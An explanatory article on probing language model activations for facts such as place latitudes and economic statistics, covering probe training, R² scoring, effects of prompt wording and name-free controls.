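# Entity Names, Prompt Wording and Probe Accuracy: Testing Claims About What a Language Model Knows

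## Probes, entity names and prompts

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from the internal activity of a larger one. For language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, the property is often a fact about something with a name, such as a city's latitude, the year a person died, or a film's release date. When the probe also predicts well for names outside its training data, researchers often conclude that the language model "represents" the fact, or knows it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method in language research to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and other properties from word vectors.

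A language model has no internal activity until someone gives it text, so every probe result depends on the prompt as well as the model. The prompt usually contains the name of an entity (a person, place, work or firm) and may contain other words. The name and the other words can each change the probe's accuracy.

Fenway Park, the baseball stadium in Boston, lies at about 42 degrees north. It is one of 29,997 places in the United States that *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses to test whether Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, holds something like a map. The test involves getting a place's latitude out of the model without asking it a question.

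### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It might cut "Fenway Park" into "F", "en", "way" and "Park". Most names take more than one token. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports a median of three tokens per name with the tokenizer of Pythia, another family of open models.

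The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. After that a small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that is already there, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector at layer ℓ as a running sum:

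h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. In Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, each activation holds 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a four-token name yields 128 activations. A probe normally takes just one of them as input, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a token. Gurnee and Tegmark trained a separate probe for every layer and mostly used the last token of the name, here "Park".

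The model's architecture makes the last token of a name a sensible place to look, even though that token's initial vector doesn't identify the entity. Before the first layer, the vector at "Park" is the model's stored entry for that token, the same for Fenway Park as for any other name ending in "Park". Only attention can bring information about "Fenway" into it.

Llama-2 and similar models learn by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once. If attention could carry information from "Park" back to "Fenway", the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. Designers therefore set the attention weight from any token to a later one to zero. Each input vector depends only on its own token. In every layer, attention adds information only from the same position and earlier ones, and the MLP processes each position separately. No activation can therefore depend on a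 later token, so the last token of a name is the first position where the model can use the whole name.

The wording of a prompt can change the activation at a name only through the words that come before it. In "What is the latitude and longitude of Fenway Park", the question comes first and can change the activation at "Park". In "Fenway Park is a place whose latitude is", the activation at "Park" is exactly what it would be if the prompt had stopped there, as long as the tokenizer splits the name in the same way. To detect an effect of the words after a name, an experimenter has to take the activation from a later token.

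The left-to-right rule also suggests why a latitude might be present at "Park" even when nobody has asked for one. Gurnee and Tegmark reason that activations at a name cannot depend on the text that follows, so training should favour activations that are useful for any question that might come next.

### Training the probe

The researcher runs each name through the language model, saves the activation at the chosen layer and token, and stacks these vectors into a matrix A with one row per place. For the American places and Llama-2-7B, A has 29,997 rows and 4,096 columns. A list y holds the true latitudes. The language model does not change. The probe receives only a row of A, not the prompt or the name.

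Next the researcher divides the places into a training set and a test set. Near-duplicates should stay in the same set, because otherwise a probe can score well by memorization. For New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark kept all locations within a complex, such as the buildings of a university, in the same set.

The usual probe for a numeric property is ridge regression. It predicts latitude by multiplying each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adding up the results, usually with a constant on top. Training finds the weights w that minimise

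‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the solution has a closed form, w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The left-hand term of the sum is the total squared error on the training places. The right-hand term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents of the training set, such as a pattern that happens to pick out three ballparks in Ohio. The penalty makes that costly: a weight has to reduce the error by enough to pay for its size.

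If there is only one column, a, and both a and y have mean zero, the ridge weight is Σay / (Σa² + λ). With Σay = 20 and Σa² = 10, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 when λ = 10. As λ grows, the weight approaches zero and every prediction approaches the average latitude. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation, fitting on some training places and checking on others, so the test set doesn't affect the choice.

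Barez and colleagues advise starting with simple, linear probes. They warn that a more expressive probe can compute a property from loosely related features, in which case its success reveals little about how the language model stores that property.

### Scoring the probe

Suppose Fenway Park falls in the test set, and the trained probe gives it a latitude of 40 instead of 42. Whether that is good depends on how far apart the places are to begin with. Out-of-sample R² builds this in. It is the share of variance in the true values that the probe predicts on items outside its training set:

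R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Here is a test set of five places, with rounded latitudes and invented predictions. The mean latitude is 38.

| Place | True latitude | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenway Park | 42 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Columbia University | 41 | 42 | 1 | 9 |
| Riverside County | 34 | 38 | 16 | 16 |
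| Space Needle | 48 | 44 | 16 | 100 |
| Everglades | 25 | 30 | 25 | 169 |
| Sum | | | 62 | 310 |

So R² = 1 − 62/310 = 0.80. A perfect probe scores 1, one that predicts 38 every time scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

R² depends on the spread of the items as much as on the errors. If the probe made the same five errors on places in New England at 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45 degrees, the squared distances from the mean would sum to 10, and R² would drop to 1 − 62/10 = −5.2. One extreme item can also dominate the score. If a new prompt pushed the Everglades prediction from 30 to 38 and left the other four alone, R² in the table would fall from 0.80 to 0.34. A comparison of two prompts should therefore use the same places and include the individual errors. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues more generally that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning, because it depends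 on how predictable the target was from simpler information.

For yes-or-no properties, such as whether a statement is true, many studies report AUC (or AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Four meanings of "the model knows X"

A high score can lead people to say "the model knows where Fenway Park is". That sentence can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence. Such ambiguity is common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals with the methods behind them, and finds that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the method supports. It attributes this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments.

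The weakest claim is that a probe can decode X from the activations. A good score on the test set is enough to establish it. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that such claims have a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. For example, in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

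A stronger claim is that a probe can decode more about X than the input text already reveals. About a quarter of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places came with a state or province attached, and they rewrote these in forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe needs very little geographic information from the model to locate a county when the state is in its name. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measured what the activations add by training one probe on a simple baseline and another on the baseline and the activations together, then counting only the improvement. That improvement can be zero. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), probes could decode how well evidence supported a medical claim, but word statistics predicted this better than the activations did.

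The claim that a probe can decode X under many wordings can be tested on a wording the probe was not trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports such a test, with probes trained on four wordings of a prompt and tested on a fifth. At layers 24 and 32, every unseen wording gave an AUC of at least 0.974. Four of the five wordings shared a cue, and at layer 8, probes trained on one of these had a mean AUC of 0.948 on the other three but 0.497, which is chance, on the wording without the cue. A study with only the four similar wordings would have missed this problem. A probe that works across wordings may still do worse on another dataset. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a probe for medical truth mostly held up when the writing style changed but lost between 0.12 and 0.21 of AUC when the statements came from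 another collection of questions.

Most readers probably take the claim to be that the model uses X. Decoding X from an activation cannot establish this, since the activation may hold information that no later layer uses. The philosopher Harding holds that a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property for a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying use to a particular task, because a representation should help to explain behaviour across a range of tasks. For Fenway Park, these might include answering questions about climate, distance and which of two stadiums is further north.

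Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model's activations. One method removes the probe's direction from the activation and checks whether the model's answers get worse. Another copies that part of the activation from one prompt into another and checks whether the answer changes to match. A null result from either method is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues note of removal, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The study of clinical evidence also tried to change the model's stated grades by intervening on the direction its probe had found. The attempt failed, and the study draws no causal conclusion from it.

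### Three ways to change a prompt

In experiments on prompts, a template is a set of words that stays fixed while the entity names vary, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of …". A bare-name prompt has no template, only the name and the special token that marks the start of a text.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (bare name) | Fenway Park |
| The words around the name | What is the latitude and longitude of Fenway Park |
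| The form of the name | FENWAY PARK |
| Whether the name is there | What is the latitude and longitude of this place |

Changing the words around the name tests whether context helps or disturbs the recall of a fact. The prompt still contains "Fenway Park", so the score should stay stable if the model retrieves the location from the name regardless of what comes before it.

Putting the name in capital letters doesn't change the surrounding words, but it can make the tokenizer split the name into different pieces, which the early layers then have to combine. If accuracy falls, the model may have had trouble recognising the name and could still contain the information about the stadium's location.

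Removing the name measures how well a probe can predict from the rest of the prompt. With a fixed template, every place produces the same prompt, and therefore the same activation and the same prediction, so R² cannot rise above 0. The test becomes informative when the remaining words differ from item to item, as in a sentence that also mentions the Boston Red Sox.

Gurnee and Tegmark changed the words around the names and, for some datasets, put the names in capitals, but they kept the name in every prompt. In their abstract, they call the representations "robust to prompting variations", which refers to these kinds of changes. They did not measure how well a probe does without the name.

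## Comparing accuracy across prompts that contain the name

Gurnee and Tegmark compared each of their altered prompts with the bare name, so the bare-name scores are the place to start.

The researchers used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and six datasets of names with a known location or date. Most of the places come from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and from census and city records. The historical figures are the 350 most famous people to die in each decade between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. The entertainment dataset contains songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020. The researchers dropped world places and works whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, because a model might never have learned about them.

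| Dataset | Items | Target | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
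| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

These are out-of-sample scores for linear probes 60% of the way through the layers. New York City has the lowest scores by far, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of its places are obscure. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones. For the 70B model, they scored 0.926 on world places, compared with 0.911 for linear probes, and 0.312 on New York City, compared with 0.359.

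Other researchers have since reproduced some of the 7B scores. Garg got 0.218 for New York City, against the published 0.219. Barenholtz got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, against 0.88 and 0.79. Rebuilding the experiment can therefore change a score by about 0.01, so a prompt effect of that size would need careful measurement.

### Gurnee and Tegmark's prompt experiment

For the prompt experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark reran the models with each kind of prompt and read the last token of the name, except in one test on headlines.

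| Prompt | Datasets | Effect on R², compared with the bare name |
|---|---|---|
| A question asking for the fact, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of Fenway Park" | all | little or none |
| A question that also gives the region, asking where in the US or in New York City the place is | US and New York City | little or none |
| Ten random tokens, drawn afresh for each name | all | clearly lower |
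| The name in capitals, such as "FENWAY PARK" | some | lower, but by less than with random tokens |
| A period after the headline, with the activation read at the period | headlines | clearly higher |

Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the score for each prompt but did not state the values, so readers can rank the effects from the text but cannot tell how large they are.

The researchers added the regional hints to help with names like "City Hall", which many cities share. The US dataset may have had little ambiguity left, because they had already removed most duplicate names of cities and counties. That explanation works less well for New York City, where an R² of 0.359 left plenty of room for improvement. If most of those places are as obscure as the researchers think, Llama-2 may have had little information about them to recall, whatever the prompt.

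The improvement with the period must come from reading a different token, since the period comes after the headline. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model stores a summary of the preceding sentence at the period.

Random tokens make no sense, and they change from one name to the next, whereas each question is the same for every name. Either difference could have lowered the score. A researcher could separate their effects by adding one prompt that uses the same random tokens for every name and another that uses sensible text that varies between names.

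It also matters whether each prompt had its own probe. A retrained probe is trained and tested on activations produced under the same template, while a transferred probe is trained under one template and tested, unchanged, under another. Gurnee and Tegmark write that they created "new activation datasets" for the prompts, which suggests that they retrained the probe each time, but they do not say so explicitly.

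Suppose that a question adds the same vector c to the activation of every place. If a probe with weights w and constant b predicts w·a + b for an activation a, it will now predict

w·(a + c) + b = w·a + b + w·c

The extra term w·c is the same for every place, so a retrained probe can cancel it by changing its constant, but a transferred probe can't. If w·c were 5 degrees, a transferred probe that was exactly right about the five places in the earlier example (Fenway Park, Columbia University, Riverside County, the Space Needle and the Everglades) would put each of them 5 degrees too far north. Its squared errors would sum to 125, and its R² would fall from 1 to 1 − 125/310 = 0.60. With retrained probes, then, "little or no effect" means that a new linear probe can still find the latitude, even though the old one might fail.

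### How far "robust" goes

Gurnee and Tegmark write "robust to prompting variations" in the abstract but only "fairly robust" in the rest of the paper, where they report that they "were surprised by the degree" to which random tokens lowered the score. "Fairly robust" fits their results better. Scores stayed about as high when a question asked for the relevant fact and when it added a correct hint about the region, but they fell when ten unrelated tokens came before the name and when the name was in capitals.

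The experiment also leaves out most of the contexts in which names normally appear in a model's input. None of the prompts asked about a different property (such as who designed Fenway Park), gave a false hint (such as "in Chicago"), or put a paragraph of ordinary prose before the name. Ordinary prose would be especially informative because it varies from name to name, like the random tokens, but is also meaningful.

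### A case where naming the property helped

At the Bank of England, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, used probes for a practical purpose: estimating economic statistics for regions and companies. They compared a bare name, such as "Orange County, California", with an unfinished sentence:

The {variable} in {region} in {year} was

The researchers used a generic prompt and a completion prompt, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". For both, they took the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, which is "was" in this example. Their main probe was a ridge regression on layer 25 of Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a newer Meta model that can follow instructions.

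They tested it on 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 companies listed in the United States. Each dataset had between 7 and 13 variables. Their main measure was Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

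Buckmann and colleagues used grouped cross-validation for the regions but not for the companies, which had no groups equivalent to states. They divided the data into five parts, keeping all counties in a state together, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on each part once. To predict unemployment in Orange County, the probe therefore had to rely on what it had learned from other states.

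The full sentence worked better than the bare name on all four regional datasets. For US companies, the two worked equally well on most variables. As with Gurnee and Tegmark's prompts, the comparison appears only in a plot. The appendix tables give scores only for the full sentence.

Those tables are mainly a comparison with the model's own answers. Buckmann and colleagues let the model finish the sentence, extracted the number from its text, and scored it on the same regions or companies as the probe. They removed answers outside a plausible range, such as an unemployment rate above 50%. Here is a selection of the Spearman correlations:

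| Dataset | Variable | Probe | Model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| US counties | unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| US counties | mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| EU regions | life expectancy | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| EU regions | burglaries per 100,000 people | 0.62 | −0.43 |
| German districts | government employees per 1,000 people | 0.64 | 0.11 |
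| US companies | total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| US companies | cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| US companies | price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The model's text was about as good as the probe, or better, for common statistics like population. The probe led by most on statistics that people rarely write about. Across the two American datasets, the probe led by an average of 16 percentage points for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

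Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it is based on. QwQ produced a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5, and did much better on the three county variables where Qwen 2.5 was worst. But it did not improve consistently, and a probe on Qwen 2.5 was still more accurate than either model's text answers on most variables.

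One reason for caution about the paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", is that the probe was trained on the true values for about 80% of the regions, while the model produced its text answers without those values. The probe could learn, for instance, that rural counties tend to have more overdue mortgages, and use that to estimate the rate in a county even if the model had never encountered that figure. But even with only 50 training examples, the probe was more accurate than the text answers on nearly all variables.

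Buckmann and colleagues also tried to predict a variable without training on its true values. A small neural network trained on the other variables did not beat the model's text answers. When they added those answers to the training data as noisy labels for the missing variable, the network beat the answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. This is better evidence that the activations held information the answers lacked, because the network saw no true values for the variable it was predicting.

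The researchers tested whether the activations were useful in practice in two applications. In the first, they deleted some values from each dataset and filled them in with standard statistical methods. For US counties, adding activations from a prompt with only the name and the year cut the average error by 14%. In the second, they trained probes on larger regions and applied them to smaller ones, for example from US states to counties. The probes were more accurate than the model's text on most variables, but with the Llama models they did worse than chance on population.

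The study also shows that the choice of prompt can change which items a comparison covers. With the unfinished sentence, the model gave a usable answer for nearly every county and company. When the prompt contained five example questions with answers, the share of usable answers about overdue mortgages fell to 20%. A plain question about companies' debt-to-equity ratios got a usable answer in 79% of cases. If the researchers had scored each prompt only on the usable answers it produced, they would have compared different sets of counties and companies.

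### Why a question helped with mortgages but not with latitude

The two experiments differ in several ways at once, so the contrast has more than one possible explanation.

The most obvious difference is which token the probe reads. Gurnee and Tegmark put the question before the name and always read the last token of the name. Buckmann and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, which is the end of the name in one condition and "was" in the other. At "was", the model is about to predict the number. At the end of "What is the latitude and longitude of Fenway Park", the next token is more likely to be a question mark. The gain from the full sentence could therefore come from naming the statistic, reading a later token, or both.

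The kind of fact may also matter. A location helps predict much of what a text might say next about a place, including its climate, its neighbours and the language people speak there, so it is useful for a model to have the location available at the name. The share of mortgages in arrears is useful much less often, and the model may compute it only when the text requires it. This would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's argument that training favours activations suited to any question that might follow, as long as common questions count for more than rare ones.

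A third possible explanation is that names such as "Orange County, California" end with the state, so with the bare name Buckmann and colleagues read the activation at "California". Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged such names, to "Iowa's Dallas County" for example, to avoid reading the activation at the name of a state. All Californian counties share that last token, so the activation there can differ between them only through attention to earlier tokens. Under grouped cross-validation, the probe also has no training examples from the state it is tested on. Company names do not have this problem, and for companies the bare name did as well as the full sentence. The explanation fits the American results, although Buckmann and colleagues did not test it.

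Differences in scoring seem a less likely cause. Buckmann and colleagues chose layer 25 because their probes did best there, which could have favoured the full sentence if they used that prompt to choose. But the layers they tried gave similar results, apart from layer 5.

Four conditions would separate most of these explanations. In each, the probe predicts a county's unemployment rate:

| Prompt | Token read |
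|---|---|
| California's Orange County | County |
| The unemployment rate in California's Orange County | County |
| The unemployment rate in California's Orange County in 2019 was | was |
| The weather in California's Orange County in 2019 was | was |

If naming the statistic is enough to improve accuracy, the second row should score higher than the first. A rise from the second row to the third would come from reading a later token, after the model has also processed the year. If the weather prompt scored as well as the unemployment prompt, the score would depend on the token's position rather than the statistic named. One run of the model covers both the second and third rows, since their prompts are identical through "County".

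### Later studies and newer models

Several researchers have reused Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets with a single prompt. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, put each world place into the question "Where is X in the world?" and read the last token of the name. They found that scores rose with model size in many model families, but they did not test the bare name for comparison.

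The models in their experiment are hard to compare because some have more context at the name than others. In Llama-2 and Pythia, the words "in the world?" come after the name, so they can't affect its activation. BERT, an older kind of model, passes information in both directions, so the same words can change its activation at the name. This extra context may partly explain a result that surprised Godey and colleagues: BERT's large version, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size.

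*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) studies the shape that places and release dates form in a model's activations. It uses Llama-2-7B and prompts that contain only the name, as Gurnee and Tegmark did three years earlier.

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, compared prompts on newer models, but for ordinary nouns instead of names. They predicted a word's concreteness, the degree to which it refers to something physical, on a scale from 1 to 5. One prompt asked for the concreteness of a word such as "window". The other gave a sentence containing the word and asked how concrete the word was in that context. In both cases the probe, a small neural network, read the last token of the prompt. The table gives the correlation between its predictions and human ratings.

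| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Context lowered the score in every model, but that doesn't mean the models became worse at judging concreteness, because the human raters had judged each word on its own. In "a window of opportunity", "window" doesn't refer to a physical window, so a model that takes the sentence into account should disagree with the rating. Before counting a lower score as a failure, a researcher should check that the correct answer is the same under both prompts. Adding "in Boston" to a prompt doesn't change the correct latitude for Fenway Park, but it can change the correct latitude for "City Hall".

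The size of the drop also depends on how the data is split into training and test sets. Ghosh and Jiang's sentences can contain the same noun more than once. Without the sentence, the prompts for a repeated noun are identical, so they all have to be in the same set. Otherwise, the probe could get some test items right by remembering them from training, which would raise accuracy most for prompts without the sentence.

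### How to run a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, a researcher tests two prompts on the same items and measures the change for each item. This method could show whether asking for the latitude helps.

1. Change one thing at a time. The question should come before the name, with the name's form and the token read staying the same. A third prompt, with an unrelated question of the same length, shows whether any effect comes from the request for latitude or just from having more words.

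2. Use the same entities for every prompt. If an item has to be dropped from one condition, drop it from all of them. Save the exact strings and check that the tokenizer splits the name in the same way each time. Garg compared strings with the originals token by token for all 186,669 items in Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets.

3. Use the same training and test sets, with related items on the same side of the split. For entertainment, Gurnee and Tegmark kept each creator's works together.

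4. Reproduce a published bare-name score before changing anything. If the result is far off, there may be a mistake in the data or the code, which could also distort the comparison.

5. Decide how to choose the layer before looking at any test scores. One option is a fixed depth, such as 60%. Another is to set aside part of the training data and pick the layer that does best on it, separately for each prompt. Barenholtz used the second method for most results and arrived at layer 24 of Llama-2-7B for both places and historical figures. Choosing the best layer from the test scores makes every prompt look better than it is, and can favour some prompts over others.

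6. Retrain the probe for each prompt, with a fresh choice of the penalty λ. It costs little to test the bare-name probe on the new activations as well. Report the two results separately, since a retrained probe can succeed where a transferred one fails.

7. Subtract the scores and calculate an interval for the difference.

For the last step, R² has a convenient property. When two prompts, A and B, use the same test items, the difference between their scores is

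R²(B) − R²(A) = (squared errors under A − squared errors under B) / squared distances from the mean

with each quantity summed over the test items. Each item's share of the difference is therefore easy to see. The next table takes the five places and the bare-name errors from the earlier example and adds invented errors for a second prompt.

| Place | Squared error, bare name | Squared error, question | Change in favour of the question |
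|---|---|---|---|
| Fenway Park | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Columbia University | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Riverside County | 16 | 9 | +7 |
| Space Needle | 16 | 25 | −9 |
| Everglades | 25 | 49 | −24 |
| Sum | 62 | 88 | −26 |

The squared distances from the mean sum to 310, so R² changes by −26/310 = −0.08, falling from 0.80 to 0.72. The Everglades account for nearly all of this drop, and the question made almost no difference for the other four places combined.

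The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some places appear twice and others not at all. The researcher then calculates both scores on this set, subtracts one from the other, and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it excludes zero, the effect is unlikely to be due to which places happened to be in the test set.

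Calculating a separate interval for each prompt and checking whether they overlap is much less sensitive. A place that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together from one resampled test set to the next. Say that each score has a standard error of 0.010 and that the correlation between them is 0.9. The standard error of the difference is then

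√(0.010² + 0.010² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.010 × 0.010) ≈ 0.0045

Treating the scores as independent would give 0.014, about three times as much, and would miss a real difference of 0.01 that the paired method could detect.

The bootstrap should also keep related items together. Places in the same country are easy or hard for many of the same reasons, so 100 French towns provide less information than 100 independent measurements. Garg resampled whole complexes of buildings for New York City, and Barenholtz resampled whole countries and centuries. This can make the intervals much wider. In one of Barenholtz's comparisons, Pythia-2.8B and a set of fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles had the same average R² on place coordinates to two decimals, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.05.

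The bootstrap described here captures only variation from the choice of test items, because it keeps the trained probes and prompt wording fixed. For a prompt with ten random tokens, the researcher should therefore repeat the whole run with several new sets of tokens and report how much the difference varies across sets.

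## Removing the name from the prompt

In all of these comparisons, the probe could still learn from the name or word the prompt asked about. A name-free control deletes or replaces the name to measure how well a probe can predict latitude from the question, the surrounding sentence, and any accidental clue that differs from place to place.

### Why a fixed template scores zero

Removing the name turns "What is the latitude and longitude of Fenway Park" into "What is the latitude and longitude of". The prompt is then the same for every place, so a probe can only predict one number. It learns to predict the training mean, m, because that number gives the smallest total squared error on the training set.

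If the n test places have a mean latitude of ȳ, the squared errors on the test set sum to

Σ(y − m)² = Σ(y − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − m)²

and putting this into the formula for R² gives

R² = −n(ȳ − m)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

This is zero if the training and test means are equal and negative otherwise. The five places used earlier have a mean of 38, and their squared distances from it sum to 310. With a training mean of 37, R² would be −5/310 = −0.016. In a large random split, the two means are nearly equal. If a fifth of the American places were in the test set, R² would typically be around −0.0002.

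Splits that hold out whole states can give much lower values. Suppose the test set is the five New England places at 41 to 45 degrees and the training mean is 38. The test mean is 43, the squared distances from it sum to 10, and predicting the training mean gives R² = −5 × 25/10 = −12.5. With a split like this, the researcher should calculate the score of the training mean and use it as the baseline instead of assuming it is near zero.

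A transferred probe also gives every place the same prediction, but it need not be near the mean. If the bare-name probe predicted 43 for the nameless question, its R² on the original five places would be −5 × 25/310 = −0.40. This negative score would show only that the template shifts the probe's output.

Other measures have their own baselines. If a probe gives every item the same score, its AUC is 0.5, and its Spearman correlation is undefined because the scores don't rank the items. If a probe always gives the same answer on a multiple-choice target, its accuracy is the share of items for which that answer is correct, which can be well above zero.

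Running this control on a fixed template mainly tests the code, because the result is known in advance. A clearly positive score means that the inputs still differ. For example, a program that replaces each token of the name with a filler token preserves the number of tokens, and names may be longer in some countries than in others.

### How much one leftover word can give away

R² can rise above zero only if something left in the prompt varies with latitude. Suppose the prompts say "this place in the Northeast" for Fenway Park and Columbia University, "this place in the West" for Riverside County and the Space Needle, and "this place in the South" for the Everglades. Places in the same region share a prompt, so the probe can make only three predictions, and the best it can do is predict each region's mean latitude. The means are 41.5, 41 and 25, so the squared errors sum to 98.5 and R² is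 1 − 98.5/310 = 0.68.

Country is even more informative for the world places. Barenholtz predicted each test place's location from the mean coordinates of the training places in the same country, with an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting each historical figure's year of death from the mean of the century gave an R² that rounds to 1.00. The deaths span nearly 2,800 years, so an error of a few decades hardly lowers R².

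These scores are higher than those of the best linear probes on bare names, which reached 0.911 for coordinates and 0.835 for year of death with Llama-2-70B. Accuracy might therefore rise if a researcher replaced "Notre-Dame" with "this place in France" and did the same for every other place.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a linear probe could use a place's country to predict its latitude. If the model's activations have a nearly independent direction for each country, the probe can weight each direction by that country's latitude and add them up. They raise this as a possible problem with their own results, since the geography would then come from the probe's training data. Barenholtz's experiments suggest that the country matters a great deal even with bare names. After removing everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, Barenholtz trained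 a new probe on the remainder, and its R² was 0.01 or less.

R² is therefore a poor way to tell whether the name adds anything to a prompt that already gives the country. A better measure is the within-country correlation, which is calculated by subtracting each country's mean from the predictions and from the true values, then correlating what is left. If a probe's predictions depend only on the country, the subtraction leaves nothing to correlate. With bare names, Barenholtz found a within-country correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, so the names helped to order places within a country, although not very well.

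### Five ways to build the control

The table starts from the prompt "The latitude of Fenway Park is", with the activation taken at "is". The last column gives the expected R² for a retrained probe when the other words are the same for every place and the split is random.

| Control | Prompt | Token read | Expected R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the name | The latitude of is | is | 0 |
| Use a generic phrase | The latitude of this place is | is | 0 |
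| Insert another name | The latitude of the Space Needle is | is | about 0 for Fenway Park's latitude, high for the Space Needle's |
| Use an alias or description | The latitude of the Red Sox's home stadium is | is | high if the model identifies the place |
| Read an earlier token | The latitude of Fenway Park is | of | 0 |

Deleting the name is informative when the remaining words differ between places, as they do in ordinary prose. If a probe still predicts Fenway Park's location well from a paragraph with the name removed, the paragraph contains other clues to the location. But software that finds names will miss some. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that 10–13% of mentions remained after names were removed from a model's training text, and that mentions of rare entities were missed more often. A researcher with a probing dataset already has a list of names to search for,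 but must still look for short forms such as "Fenway".

Deleting the name also leaves the sentence ungrammatical. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments, adding ten random tokens before a name lowered probe scores, so a drop after deleting the name may partly reflect the model's difficulty with ungrammatical text.

Replacing the name with a pronoun or generic phrase keeps the sentence grammatical. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used substitutes such as "He", "She", "It" and "The city" to find answers that a model would give whatever the subject. For example, they changed "Tokyo is the capital city of" to "It is the capital city of" and checked whether the model's top answer to the original prompt was also among its ten most likely answers to the new one.

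If the phrase that replaces the name varies from item to item, it can give the probe a clue. "This pier" implies that a New York place is on the waterfront, and "she" might shift the expected year of death if the dataset contains more women from recent centuries. Using "this place" for every place avoids the problem. If the sentence needs a more specific phrase, a probe trained only on the type of place will show how much the phrase reveals.

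Inserting another entity's name tests whether the prediction depends on the name or the words around it. If the prompt is "Red Sox fans filled the Space Needle", a prediction near Seattle's latitude of 48 degrees suggests that the probe depends mostly on the name, and one near Boston's latitude of 42 suggests that the context matters more. The researcher should assign the inserted names at random and score each prediction against both latitudes. For a transferred probe, the inserted names should also come from the test set, so that the probe wasn't trained on their locations.

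R² against the original latitude y can be very low even when the probe works perfectly. With a fixed template and random swaps, a perfect transferred probe predicts the latitude y′ of the inserted place. Because the two places are independent, the average of (y − y′)² is twice the variance of latitude, so R² is 1 − 2 = −1 against the original latitude and 1 against the inserted one.

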